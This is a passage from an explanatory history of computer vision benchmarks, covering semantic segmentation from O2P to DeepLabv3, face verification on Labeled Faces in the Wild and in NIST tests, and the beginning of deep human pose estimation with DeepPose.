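Ordinary pooling averages each number across a region's descriptors. Second-order pooling averages the products of pairs of numbers, so it also records which values occur together. Suppose one region has the descriptors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both average to (0.5, 0.5), but the product of the two numbers averages 0 in the first region and 0.5 in the second, so second-order pooling can distinguish them.

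The R-CNN paper tested its features inside O2P's software, on the same regions. One set of features was computed from the rectangular window around a region, and another from the same window with everything outside the region masked out. On the VOC 2011 validation images, the window features scored 43.0% and the masked ones 43.7%, both below O2P's 46.4%, but the two sets combined scored 47.9%. On the test images, the combined features scored 47.9% and O2P 47.6%, which the paper considered a likely tie.

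In object detection, a similar swap of features on shared proposals had added about 15 points. One reason for the difference is that R-CNN's developers didn't fine-tune the network for segmentation, and fine-tuning had added 8 points in detection. Off-the-shelf ImageNet features tied overall with features that people had designed for this task, though they were 13 points better on birds and 19 points worse on horses.

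*Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues, 2014) added fine-tuning in a system called SDS. SDS takes 2,000 regions per image from a newer proposal method and passes each through two AlexNet-style networks, one for the whole window and one for the masked region. The researchers trained the two networks jointly, then used linear SVMs to classify the regions. A further step corrects each outline using superpixels (small clusters of similar neighbouring pixels) and a coarse 10-by-10 prediction of the object's shape. O2P's pasting step then produces the final labels. SDS scored 52.6% on VOC 2011 and 51.6% on VOC 2012, where O2P scored 47.8%.

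The gain was much larger than 4 to 5 points when Hariharan and colleagues scored the systems on outlining each object separately. An outline counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than half. Average precision rose from 25.2% with O2P's features to 49.7% with SDS, though the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because O2P wasn't designed to separate objects. SDS's remaining false detections were mostly badly outlined objects, and correcting them would have added about 16 points. Confusion with similar classes or the background barely lowered the score.

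### Turning a classifier into a pixel labeller

Long and colleagues' fully convolutional network (FCN) needs no regions, superpixels or SVMs. It starts from VGG, the 16-layer classifier that had also improved R-CNN.

VGG's first fully connected layer computes weighted sums over a 7×7 map of features. Each sum is the same calculation as a 7×7 convolution filter applied at a single position. A larger photograph produces a larger map, so if the layer is treated as a convolution, the filter can slide across the map and the network outputs a grid of predictions with the same weights. This is faster than classifying each window separately, because overlapping windows share most of the computation. AlexNet takes 1.2 milliseconds to classify one window, so 100 windows would take 120 milliseconds, while the convolutional version produces a 10×10 grid in 22.

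The researchers replaced the layer that scored ImageNet's 1,000 classes with one that gives 21 scores at each grid position. The positions are 32 pixels apart, so the grid of scores has to be enlarged to the size of the photograph. Bilinear interpolation does this by taking weighted averages of neighboring scores. If "dog" scores 2 at one position and 6 at the next, a pixel a quarter of the way between them gets 3. A network layer can perform the same operation, and training can adjust its weights. FCN learns the weights for its intermediate enlargements but keeps the final one bilinear.

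Enlarging a coarse grid produces blobs, so FCN adds skip connections from earlier layers, whose features are closer together. A small extra layer computes 21 class scores at each position from features 16 pixels apart. FCN doubles the coarse grid's resolution to match and adds the two sets of scores. Repeating this with features 8 pixels apart gives the version called FCN-8s. In a later test, predictions from the two skip layers alone scored only 22.4% and 9.2%, but adding them to the final layer's predictions raised the score from 63.6% to 65.5%.

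Training minimises the sum of the classification errors at all pixels and adjusts every layer. Freezing the features and training only the final classifier lowered the coarse version's score from 63.6% to 46.6%. The frozen VGG features therefore did about as well as O2P, although the comparison is rough because the test images differed.

FCN-8s scored 62.2% on VOC 2012, a relative gain of 20% over SDS. It took about 0.2 seconds per image, compared with around 50 for SDS. The journal version of *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016) raised the score to 67.2%, a relative gain of 30% over SDS.

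The extra five points came mostly from better training. The researchers had originally updated the weights after every 20 images, which scored 51.9% in a controlled comparison on validation images. Updating after each image scored 60.7%, and giving more weight to recent updates raised this to 63.6%. As with R-CNN, the network could do much better than its first published result.

### The design or the backbone?

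FCN differed from SDS in its backbone as well as its design. Shelhamer and colleagues report that FCN scored only 48.0% on validation images when it used AlexNet instead of VGG, with the same enlarged training set. SDS, which used AlexNet-style networks, had reached 52.6% on the VOC 2011 test. This suggests that FCN's lead depended heavily on VGG, but it doesn't prove that regions were better, because the images and training settings differed.

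Other systems from the end of 2014 support this. Convolutional feature masking, from Jifeng Dai and colleagues at Microsoft, used VGG but kept region proposals, and reached 61.8% on VOC 2012. Zoom-out used VGG to classify superpixels and reached 64.4%. Both were within about two points of FCN's original score.

PASCAL-Context gives a second comparison. It labels whole scenes in VOC photographs, including surroundings such as grass and sky, and its standard task covers the 59 most frequent classes. The two versions of the FCN paper cite different results for convolutional feature masking:

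| System | Mean IU, 2014 version | Mean IU, 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| O2P | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Convolutional feature masking | 31.5% | 34.4% |
| FCN-8s | 35.1% | 39.1% |

In both versions, a system that kept region proposals had already achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain from O2P to FCN. Replacing the features improved results much more than removing the proposals did.

A convolutional network without a large pre-trained backbone had not beaten the engineered systems. On SIFT Flow, a collection of 2,688 images with 33 classes, a small network from LeCun's group labelled at most 78.5% of pixels correctly, compared with 78.6% for the best engineered system and 85.9% for FCN. The small network's near tie with the engineered system fits LeCun's recollection that his group's networks matched the state of the art on this task before vision researchers took much notice.

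### Adding a model of neighbouring labels

FCN predicts the label at each pixel separately, and nothing in it requires two similar pixels side by side to agree. Vision researchers already had a method for this. A conditional random field, or CRF, assigns a cost, called an energy, to every possible labelling of the whole image:

$E(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} \theta_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$.

The first term is the cost of giving pixel $i$ the label $x_i$. It is usually $-\log P(x_i)$, where a classifier supplies the probability. The second term penalises pairs of pixels with different labels. In the version that Philipp Krähenbühl and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2011, the penalty for such a pair is

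$w_1 \exp\left(-\dfrac{|p_i - p_j|^2}{2\sigma_\alpha^2} - \dfrac{|I_i - I_j|^2}{2\sigma_\beta^2}\right) + w_2 \exp\left(-\dfrac{|p_i - p_j|^2}{2\sigma_\gamma^2}\right)$,

where $p$ is a pixel's position and $I$ its colour. The penalty is large for nearby pixels of similar colour and small across a sharp edge.

Suppose a classifier gives one pixel a 90% chance of being dog and its neighbour only 40%, with background as the alternative. Labelled separately, the first becomes dog and the second background, and their negative log probabilities add up to 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62. Labelling both as dog gives a higher total, 0.11 + 0.92 = 1.03. If the pixels have similar colours and the penalty for different labels is 0.5, the total for the split labelling rises to 1.12, so the CRF labels both pixels dog. If an edge separates them and the penalty is only 0.1, that total is 0.72 and the CRF keeps the split.

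Krähenbühl and Koltun's model includes every pair of pixels, however far apart, or about 31 billion pairs in a 500-by-500 image. Finding the optimal labelling exactly is infeasible. They approximate it with mean-field inference, which starts with the classifier's probabilities and repeatedly updates those at each pixel using the current probabilities at all the others. Fast filtering methods reduce the time to about half a second.

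In *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2014) ran a fully connected CRF on the output of a network based on VGG and called the combination DeepLab. Traditional CRFs connected only nearby pixels and smoothed the noisy output of weak classifiers. The network's output was already smooth, and more smoothing could do harm, so DeepLab used the CRF to recover sharp outlines.

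DeepLab also needed a finer grid than VGG's, so it removed the downsampling at VGG's last two pooling layers, leaving predictions 8 pixels apart. To keep the later filters covering the same part of the image, it spaced out their weights, a technique known as atrous or dilated convolution. Three weights with one-pixel gaps between them cover five pixels instead of three, without adding weights to learn.

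These are DeepLab's scores on VOC 2012 validation images:

| Network | Without CRF | With CRF |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| Each prediction uses a wider area | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| The same, with features from earlier layers | 64.2% | 68.7% |

The CRF added 4 to 5 points in each case, about as much as both improvements to the network combined. If recognition were perfect, an 8-pixel grid would lower the score by only 3.6 points, so the CRF probably also corrected errors that the coarse grid didn't cause. Chen and colleagues point out that the same CRF had improved an older engineered classifier only from 27.6% to 29.1%. In this case, a hand-designed model became more useful once a network supplied its inputs.

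DeepLab's first version scored 66.4% on the VOC 2012 test, 4.2 points above the original FCN. Later revisions of the paper raised this to 71.6%.

### From post-processing to a layer, and then out

DeepLab trained its network first, then searched for good CRF settings on 100 validation images, so errors in the final labelling couldn't change the network's weights.

Zheng, Jayasumana and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed this separation by rewriting one round of mean-field inference as a stack of network layers:

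1. Filter the current probabilities over the whole image, so that similar pixels influence each other.
2. Combine the filters' outputs in a weighted sum.
3. Apply a table of penalties for each pair of labels.
4. Subtract the result from the network's original scores.
5. Convert the new scores back into probabilities.

The second and third steps are 1×1 convolutions. Repeating the stack gives a recurrent network, one that applies the same layers several times, and backpropagation can pass through all the rounds into the convolutional network underneath. Training can then set some of the CRF's parameters, such as a smaller penalty for "person" next to "bicycle" than for "sky" next to "bicycle". Zheng and colleagues kept the filter widths and the general form of the model fixed.

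CRF-RNN reached 74.7%, 3 points above DeepLab. *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that training the CRF jointly with the network beat applying it afterwards, although other differences between the two systems may explain part of the lead over DeepLab.

*DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016) describes the next version of the system, which still ran a CRF after the network and scored 79.7%. By then Koltun, who had helped create the fully connected CRF, had co-written a paper on a network that used dilated convolutions to label pixels precisely without one. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) also dropped the CRF in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, and their DeepLabv3 reached 85.7%.

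DeepLabv3 also changed the training and the use of context from the whole image, so its 6-point gain doesn't measure the effect of removing the CRF. One of these changes may help explain why the network could do without the CRF. Earlier versions of DeepLab shrank the correct labels by a factor of 8 during training, which erased fine detail. Chen and colleagues found it important to keep the labels at full size and enlarge the predictions instead. The network could then learn from errors along thin structures and outlines that the CRF had repaired in earlier versions.

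### Which parts lasted

The VOC 2012 results show which engineered components remained at each stage:

| System | Year | Engineered structure | Mean IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2P | 2012 | region proposals | 47.8% |
| SDS | 2014 | region proposals, superpixels | 51.6% |
| Convolutional feature masking | 2014 | region proposals | 61.8% |
| FCN-8s, first version | 2014 | none | 62.2% |
| Zoom-out | 2014 | superpixels | 64.4% |
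| DeepLab, first version | 2014 | CRF | 66.4% |
| DeepLab, revised | 2015 | CRF | 71.6% |
| CRF-RNN | 2015 | CRF, trained with the network | 74.7% |
| FCN-8s, journal version | 2016 | none | 67.2% |
| DeepLab, second system | 2016 | CRF | 79.7% |
| DeepLabv3 | 2017 | none | 85.7% |

The descriptors disappeared first, and no system after O2P in the table uses SIFT to classify regions or pixels. The models of structure lasted longer. From late 2014 to 2016, every system in the table that beat FCN used superpixels or a CRF. A researcher who discarded these tools in 2014, expecting learning to do better eventually, would have scored several points lower for two years, although by 2017 that expectation had proved correct for the CRF.

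Region proposals survived in tasks that required telling individual objects apart. FCN gives every dog pixel the same label, so two dogs standing together become one patch. Mask R-CNN, a 2017 successor to Faster R-CNN, separates them by proposing boxes and then predicting a mask inside each, much as SDS had classified and refined candidate regions.

The spatial pyramid also survived in a new form. DeepLabv3 applies filters with several spacings in parallel to the same features, and adds a summary of the whole image. Chen and colleagues credit spatial pyramid pooling as the inspiration for this design. The pyramid is now used to recognise objects of different sizes, and the network learns all the filters during training.

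Segmentation research has since moved to larger datasets, such as Cityscapes, which contains street scenes, and many newer systems use transformers. General-purpose models such as Meta's Segment Anything (2023) can outline an object that a user points to, without assigning it a class from a fixed list.

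## Face verification: the network or the training data?

In detection and segmentation, it is hard to separate the benefit of learned features from the benefit of ImageNet's extra labelled images. Face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, is a good task for separating the effect of the network from the effect of the data. ImageNet's classes don't distinguish one person from another, so face researchers collected their own photographs, in sets ranging from about 100,000 images to 500 million.

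### Six thousand pairs of faces

The usual test was *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), released in 2007 by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues. They assembled 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people from news articles on the web because they wanted pictures that had not been taken for face recognition. They found the faces with an automatic detector that worked best on faces seen from the front, so the collection has few side views.

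A system sees two photographs and answers "same" or "different". The final test has 6,000 pairs in ten folds of 600, and half the pairs in each fold match. Researchers train on nine folds, test on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every fold. No person appears in more than one fold, so a system can't succeed by memorising the people it trained on. If $p_i$ is the accuracy on fold $i$ and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ten accuracies, the reported score and its standard error are

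$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i$ and $SE = \hat\sigma / \sqrt{10}$.

Random guessing gets 50% of the pairs right on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Unlike the organisers of PASCAL VOC, Huang and colleagues published the test labels, and they asked researchers to use them as rarely as possible.

The original rules allowed two kinds of training. In the restricted version, researchers knew only whether each pair matched. In the unrestricted version they also knew the names, so if one pair showed two photographs of George W. Bush and another showed two more, they could combine the four into new matching pairs. Both versions were written for researchers who trained on LFW alone, but many soon added other photographs. *Labeled Faces in the Wild: Updates and New Reporting Procedures* (Huang and Learned-Miller, 2014) replaced the two versions with six. The strictest forbid outside images, and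 the most permissive allows any number of outside faces with names, as long as none of the people appear in the test. The best-known networks all belong in the most permissive category.

### What counts as human performance

Kumar et al. (2009) measured how accurately people verify faces on LFW. They showed each pair of photographs to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, asked how confident they were that both showed the same person, and averaged the answers. The averaged answers were 99.20% accurate on the original photographs. Accuracy fell to 97.53% when the researchers blacked out everything except the face. When they hid only the face, accuracy was still 94.27%, partly because some photographs of the same person have the same background.

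The figure of 97.53% became the usual definition of human-level performance, but it comes from averaging the answers of ten workers, who will usually do better together than one person alone. Many of the faces also belong to celebrities, so the workers may have recognised some of them instead of comparing two strangers.

### Engineered systems reached 96%

The leading hand-designed descriptor for faces was the local binary pattern (LBP). It compares a pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each darker one. If the pixel has brightness 50 and its neighbours, in order, have 60, 70, 40, 30, 20, 45, 55 and 52, the pattern is 11000011, or 195 in decimal. Making the whole photograph brighter doesn't change the pattern. A histogram then counts how often each pattern occurs in a small area, much as SIFT counts edge directions.

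In 2013, Dong Chen and colleagues computed these histograms at several scales around many points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. This gave about 100,000 numbers per face, which they compressed and passed to a classifier called Joint Bayesian.

Joint Bayesian treats a face's description as $x = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ stays the same in all photographs of a person and $\varepsilon$ varies with pose, lighting and expression. Both follow normal distributions, and training estimates how widely each one varies. The score for two photographs is

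$r(x_1, x_2) = \log \dfrac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{same person})}{P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{different people})}$.

Suppose the description is a single number with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 between people and a variance of 0.25 between photographs of one person. If both photographs have the value 0, that pair of values is 1.7 times as probable if they show the same person as if they show different people. If both have the value 2, the ratio is 6.9. A plain distance would treat the two cases alike, since the photographs agree perfectly in both. The ratio is higher in the second case because sharing an unusual value is stronger evidence of a match, just as two people with the same rare surname are more likely to be related than two Smiths.

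*DeepFace*, by Taigman, Yang and colleagues, lists scores of 92.42% for the original Joint Bayesian system of 2012 and 95.17% for the version with high-dimensional LBP. Another 2013 system reached 96.33% by training Joint Bayesian on 99,773 photographs of 2,995 people, then adapting it to LFW. Engineered systems were therefore already learning from large numbers of outside faces. Berg and Belhumeur (2012) went further in *Tom-vs-Pete Classifiers and Identity-Preserving Alignment*, training many linear classifiers, each to tell one particular person from another, and describing new faces by the classifiers' outputs. Their system scored 93.30%.

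Engineered systems kept improving on LFW, without the plateau that Girshick and colleagues described in object detection. The best system in 2009, by Kumar and his co-authors, was 85.29% accurate. Over the next four years, the engineered systems' error rate fell from 14.7% to 3.7%, or by about 29% a year.

### How DeepFace works

DeepFace, from Facebook and Tel Aviv University, appeared in 2014. Its first stage is an engineered one that rotates every face to the front:

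1. A regression method working on LBP histograms finds six points: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and points on the mouth. The system rotates, scales and shifts the picture to put them in standard positions.
2. A second regression finds 67 points over the whole face.
3. The system matches these to 67 points that the researchers placed by hand on an average 3D face, and estimates the camera's viewpoint.
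4. It divides the face into triangles between the points and warps each one, which produces a frontal view of 152 by 152 pixels.

Convolution suits objects that can appear anywhere in a photograph, but in an aligned face the left eye is always in the same place. After two convolutional layers, DeepFace therefore uses three locally connected layers, which learn separate filters for every position. The area between the eyes and eyebrows, for example, gets different filters from the area between the nose and mouth, which is less useful for telling people apart. As a result, the network has more than 120 million weights, over 95% of them in the locally and fully connected layers.

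Taigman and colleagues trained it on 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people. The task was to name the person, so the last layer gives each person $k$ a score $o_k$, which becomes a probability

$p_k = \exp(o_k) / \sum_h \exp(o_h)$,

and training minimises $-\log p_k$ for the correct person. They then discarded the last layer and used the one below it as a description of any face, including the faces of people the network had never seen.

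These are the results on LFW:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 87.9% |
| 3D alignment, LBP and an SVM instead of the network | 91.4% |
| Network with 2D alignment only | 94.3% |
| Network with 3D alignment, plain similarity | 95.92% |
| The same, with a similarity measure trained on LFW pairs | 97.00% |
| Several networks combined | 97.35% |

When both used the same 3D alignment, the network beat a simple LBP classifier by 5.6 points. But without the 3D model, the network, trained on 4.4 million faces, scored below the 95.17% of high-dimensional LBP. Taigman and colleagues call their 95.92% result "unsupervised" because it used no LFW labels, but it wouldn't qualify as unsupervised under the rules of Huang and Learned-Miller, which exclude training on any faces labelled by name.

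### Why one point can be a large gain

DeepFace made about 28% fewer mistakes on LFW than the best engineered system, 159 compared with about 220, although its accuracy was only 1.02 points higher. Accuracy is a misleading scale near 100% because a small gain can remove a large share of the remaining errors. One point on LFW is 60 pairs, so improving from 60% to 61% reduces mistakes by 2.5%, from 2,400 to 2,340, while improving from 98% to 99% reduces them by half, from 120 to 60.

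DeepFace's lead equals almost exactly one year of progress at the rate of the engineered systems. The lead is also a little uncertain, because it is smaller than the standard error of 1.08 points that Taigman and colleagues list for the 96.33% result. Chance alone would produce a standard error of only about 0.24 points on 6,000 pairs, so the 1.08 may be the spread between individual folds.

DeepFace beat engineered systems by a much wider margin on YouTube Faces, a test with 5,000 pairs of videos. The four engineered systems in the DeepFace paper scored between 78.9% and 79.7%, while a single DeepFace network scored 91.4%. Training on Facebook snapshots may have prepared the network better for video, where frames are often blurred, because the snapshots vary more in quality than the professional photographs in LFW.

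### What the four million photographs contributed

Taigman and colleagues retrained the network on random subsets of their photographs that still included all 4,030 people. They measured how often it misidentified people in newer photographs they had set aside.

| Share of the photographs | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 million | 20.7% |
| 20% | 0.9 million | 15.1% |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 10.9% |
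| 100% | 4.4 million | 8.7% |

The first doubling of the training set removed 27% of the errors and the last removed 20%, so extra photographs became a little less useful but still helped at 4.4 million. With all the photographs, the error rate rose to 11.2% when the second convolutional layer was removed, 12.6% when two of the locally connected layers were removed, and 13.5% when all three were removed. Removing these three of the network's nine layers therefore did about as much harm as removing between half and four-fifths of the photographs.

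The researchers had the opposite problem when they trained a network directly to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. LFW had only about 9,000 training photographs, and the network, which had 120 million weights, badly overfitted them. To make this version work, they had to collect 30 photographs each of 100,000 more people. In 2012, Gary Huang and colleagues had built a deep network for LFW without a large collection of labelled faces. It reached only about 88% accuracy, even with LBP features.

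We can't tell from these experiments how an engineered system would have done with 4.4 million faces. Taigman and colleagues argue that older methods such as SVMs can make only limited use of so much data. Their claim is plausible and matches what happened on ImageNet in 2011, but they didn't test it on their own photographs.

### Similar data, different features

A better comparison comes from DeepID, which Yi Sun, Xiaogang Wang and Xiaoou Tang developed at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2014. DeepID trains 60 small convolutional networks, each on a different patch or scale of the face, to tell thousands of people apart. It then passes their outputs to Joint Bayesian, the same classifier the best LBP systems used.

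High-dimensional LBP with Joint Bayesian had reached 95.17% using about 100,000 outside photographs. DeepID reached 96.05% with about 88,000, so replacing the features removed some 18% of the errors with slightly less data. Sun and colleagues then trained on 203,000 photographs, and DeepID rose to 97.20%, removing another 29%. These shares are approximate because the two photograph collections differed. They suggest that both the network and the data mattered, and that with around 100,000 faces a network had only a modest advantage. The best engineered system of 2013, which also adapted its classifier to LFW, was still slightly ahead at that size. With the same kind of adaptation and the larger collection, DeepID scored 97.45%, slightly above DeepFace, which had used more than twenty times as many photographs.

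Engineered features had one more success in April 2014, when Chaochao Lu and Tang reported 98.52% with GaussianFace. This was higher than both DeepFace and the first DeepID, and was the first published score above the human 97.53%. GaussianFace uses a Gaussian process rather than a deep network. This statistical method predicts whether two faces belong to the same person from the pair's similarity to training pairs, and estimates how certain the prediction is. GaussianFace took patch descriptors such as LBP as input and trained on LFW and four other face collections.

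GaussianFace is strong evidence that hand-designed face features had not reached their limit by 2014, but the method was hard to scale. Training time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples take a thousand times as long. Lu and Tang used approximations to reduce the training time. With a network, each training pass over ten times as many photographs takes roughly ten times as long, and within months networks were ahead again.

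### Training for the comparison itself

DeepFace and the first DeepID learned to name people and only afterwards compared faces. DeepID2, later in 2014, trained its networks on both tasks. For two photographs with network outputs $f_i$ and $f_j$, it added the penalty

$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f_i - f_j\|^2$ if they show the same person, and $\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ m - \|f_i - f_j\|)^2$ if they don't.

The first part of the penalty pulls photographs of one person together, and the second pushes photographs of different people apart until they are a distance $m$ apart. Learning to name people mainly teaches the network to tell individuals apart, while the penalty also teaches it to ignore changes in expression or lighting. DeepID2 scored 99.15% using the same 203,000 photographs as DeepID and made a third as many mistakes, although Sun and colleagues had also changed which patches of the face they used.

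FaceNet, which Florian Schroff and colleagues at Google published in 2015, dropped the naming task altogether. It trains on triplets: an anchor photograph $a$, another photograph $p$ of the same person, and a photograph $n$ of somebody else. Its triplet loss is

$L = \sum \max\left(0,\ \|f(a) - f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a) - f(n)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$.

The loss is zero when the stranger's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the matching photograph's by at least a margin $\alpha$. If the margin is 0.2 and the matching photograph is at a squared distance of 0.5, a stranger at 0.6 produces a loss of 0.1, so training moves the three points. A stranger at 0.9 produces no loss, so the network doesn't change. Most randomly chosen strangers look different enough from the anchor to produce no loss, so Schroff and colleagues had to search each batch for difficult triplets. After training, verification needs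 no SVM or Joint Bayesian, because the distance between two outputs is enough to decide whether the faces match.

FaceNet trained on 200 million photographs of eight million people. Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman note in *Deep Face Recognition* that this was almost a thousand times the size of any public collection of faces. To help other researchers compete, they built a public collection of 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. They saved much of the labour by having weaker classifiers rank the candidate photographs before people checked them. Their network, usually called VGG Face, scored 98.95% on LFW.

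### Comparing systems by the size of their data

The table puts the main systems in order of the number of labelled faces they trained on.

| System | Training photographs | Accuracy | Mistakes in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID, smaller collection | 88,000 | 96.05% | 237 |
| High-dimensional LBP | 100,000 | 95.17% | 290 |
| Joint Bayesian, adapted to LFW | 100,000 | 96.33% | 220 |
| DeepID | 203,000 | 97.45% | 153 |
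| DeepID2 | 203,000 | 99.15% | 51 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 98.95% | 63 |
| DeepFace, one network | 4.4 million | 97.00% | 180 |
| FaceNet, without alignment | 200 million | 98.87% | 68 |
| FaceNet, with alignment | 200 million | 99.63% | 22 |
| Facebook's successor to DeepFace | 500 million | 98.37% | 98 |

Above 200,000 training photographs, the amount of data predicts accuracy poorly. The Facebook system trained on 500 million photographs, about 200 times as many as VGG Face, made more mistakes. FaceNet without alignment used 77 times as much data as VGG Face and did no better. Aligning the faces first cut FaceNet's mistakes by two-thirds, the same reduction that DeepID2 achieved over DeepID.

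Parkhi and colleagues' results on YouTube Faces provide another test of training method. After learning to name people, their network scored 91.6%, almost the same as DeepFace. Further training, which adjusted its outputs for comparing faces, raised the score to 97.3%. FaceNet scored 95.1% on the same test.

The experiments with DeepFace and DeepID show that more data still improved a given method. Clearly beating the engineered systems seems to have required a large labelled collection, but a few hundred thousand photographs were enough. Beyond that, researchers gained at least as much by changing what they trained the network to do as by adding data. R-CNN's score had also risen quickly without a new kind of network.

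DeepFace aligned faces with a 3D model, its most elaborate engineered part, which added between one and three percentage points of accuracy. FaceNet soon beat the complete DeepFace system without any alignment, and later systems that did align faces mostly used much simpler methods.

### After LFW

By 2015, the best systems made so few mistakes on LFW that it was hard to rank them, and some of the remaining mistakes were errors in the labels. LFW also has only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to measure the false match rate that a passport gate might allow, such as one in 100,000 comparisons. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) reached 99.5% on LFW but found that their system was still clearly worse than people in a real security check.

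Harder tests followed. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2016) describes one in which a system has to find a person among up to a million other faces. Another, IJB-A, includes faces that automatic detectors would have missed, and Blanton (2016) argued that the test therefore needed its own measurement of human performance.

The most trusted results now come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on photographs the developers have never seen. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, repeated a 2013 test that searched for police photographs among 1.6 million people. The best algorithm of 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, and the best of 2018 failed in 0.23%. Grother and colleagues credit convolutional networks for the improvement,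 which they call a revolution. From 2010 to 2013 the leading developer had reduced its misses by only about 30%, so progress in commercial face recognition sped up far more than progress on LFW did. But NIST doesn't see how the software works or which photographs it was trained on, so its tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the network and how much from the training data.

NIST has since renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In 2026, the best algorithms failed to match 0.20% of genuine pairs of police photographs at a setting that allows one false match in 100,000, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. Searches also continue to improve. One developer's 2026 entry missed 0.13% of travellers when it compared border photographs with visa photographs, down from 0.22%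 for its 2025 entry, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*. Photographs from self-service kiosks remain much harder to match. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports an error rate of 0.53% for one algorithm on these photographs, while the other leading algorithms fail on nearly 4% of genuine pairs.

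## Human pose estimation: did learning replace the model of the body?

Human pose estimation means locating a person's joints, such as elbows, hips and ankles, in an image. Before 2014, most systems combined a detector for each body part with a model of how the parts fit together. Bones constrain a wrist's position much more tightly than neighbouring pixels constrain each other's labels, so one would expect a hand-built model of structure to be harder to replace in pose estimation than in segmentation.

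### Scoring a stick figure

Researchers first scored pose estimates limb by limb, using the percentage of correct parts (PCP). In its strict form, a limb counts as correct if both predicted ends lie within half the limb's length of the true ends. Suppose a forearm is 40 pixels long and a system places the elbow 25 pixels off and the wrist 10 pixels off. The forearm counts as wrong because the elbow's error exceeds 20 pixels. A looser form averages the two errors, which gives 17.5 pixels, so the forearm passes. The choice of form can change scores considerably. *Articulated Pose Estimation by a Graphical Model with Image Dependent Pairwise Relations* (Chen and Yuille, 2014) lists one engineered system's forearm score on stills from a television series as 68.6% in the loose form and 57.5% in the strict one.

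PCP also gives short limbs less room for error. Later benchmarks therefore score each joint separately and use one tolerance for the whole body. PCKh, the percentage of correct keypoints relative to head size, usually counts a predicted joint as correct if it lies within half a head size of the true position. If the head measures 60 pixels, each prediction can be off by up to 30 pixels.

Three image datasets matter here. Leeds Sports Pose (LSP) has 1,000 training and 1,000 test images of athletes, and a later extension added 10,000 training images. FLIC has about 5,000 frames from Hollywood films, mostly of upright people facing the camera, with labels for the upper body only. *2D Human Pose Estimation* (Andriluka, Pishchulin and colleagues, 2014) introduced the largest, MPII, which has about 25,000 images showing 40,000 people in a wide range of activities. Like the PASCAL VOC organisers,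 its makers withhold the test labels, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *MPII Human Pose Dataset*.

### A tree of parts joined by springs

The standard engineered approach was the pictorial structure, which Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager proposed in 1973. It represents the body as a tree in which, for example, the wrist connects to the elbow and the elbow to the shoulder. Each possible pose has an energy, and the best pose is the one with the lowest:

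$E(l_1, \dots, l_n) = \sum_{i} m_i(l_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} d_{ij}(l_i, l_j)$.

Here $l_i$ is the position of part $i$, and $m_i$ is low where the image looks like that part. The second sum covers only connected pairs. Each term $d_{ij}$ grows as two parts move away from their usual relative position, as if a spring joined them. The deformable part models used in object detection are pictorial structures in which every part connects directly to the root.

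With 14 joints and 10,000 possible positions for each, there are $10^{56}$ poses. The tree structure lets an algorithm find the best one exactly without trying them all. Starting at the ends of the limbs, it finds the best wrist position for every possible elbow position and stores the score. It then does the same for every shoulder position, adding the stored scores, and continues to the root, where it picks the best position and traces the choices back outwards. For each of the 13 connected pairs of joints, it compares every pair of positions, about 1.3 billion in all. *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures*, by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, made the method practical by using a distance transform, which for quadratic springs makes the running time grow with the number of positions instead of its square.

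The tree also doesn't link the two legs to each other, so a characteristic mistake is to place both on the same visible leg. Fixed springs are a poor compromise too, since any loose enough for a gymnast hardly constrain someone standing still. In 2013, Leonid Pishchulin and colleagues improved results with "poselets", detectors that recognise arrangements of several parts and so give evidence about the whole pose.

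Engineered systems were still improving. In Chen and Yuille's table, the best strict PCP on LSP rises from 60.8% in 2011, for Yi Yang and Deva Ramanan's system, to 64.3% in 2012 and 69.2% in 2013, for Pishchulin's second system of that year.

### DeepPose predicts coordinates directly

Toshev and Szegedy (2013), in *DeepPose*, discarded the tree, the springs and the part detectors. They took an AlexNet-style network and replaced its class scores with two coordinates for each joint, which makes 28 numbers for 14 joints. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and true positions,

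$\sum_i \| y_i - \psi_i(x) \|^2$,

where $y_i$ is the true position of joint $i$, relative to a box around the person, and $\psi_i(x)$ is the network's prediction from the image $x$. Szegedy had treated object detection as regression too, in DetectorNet.

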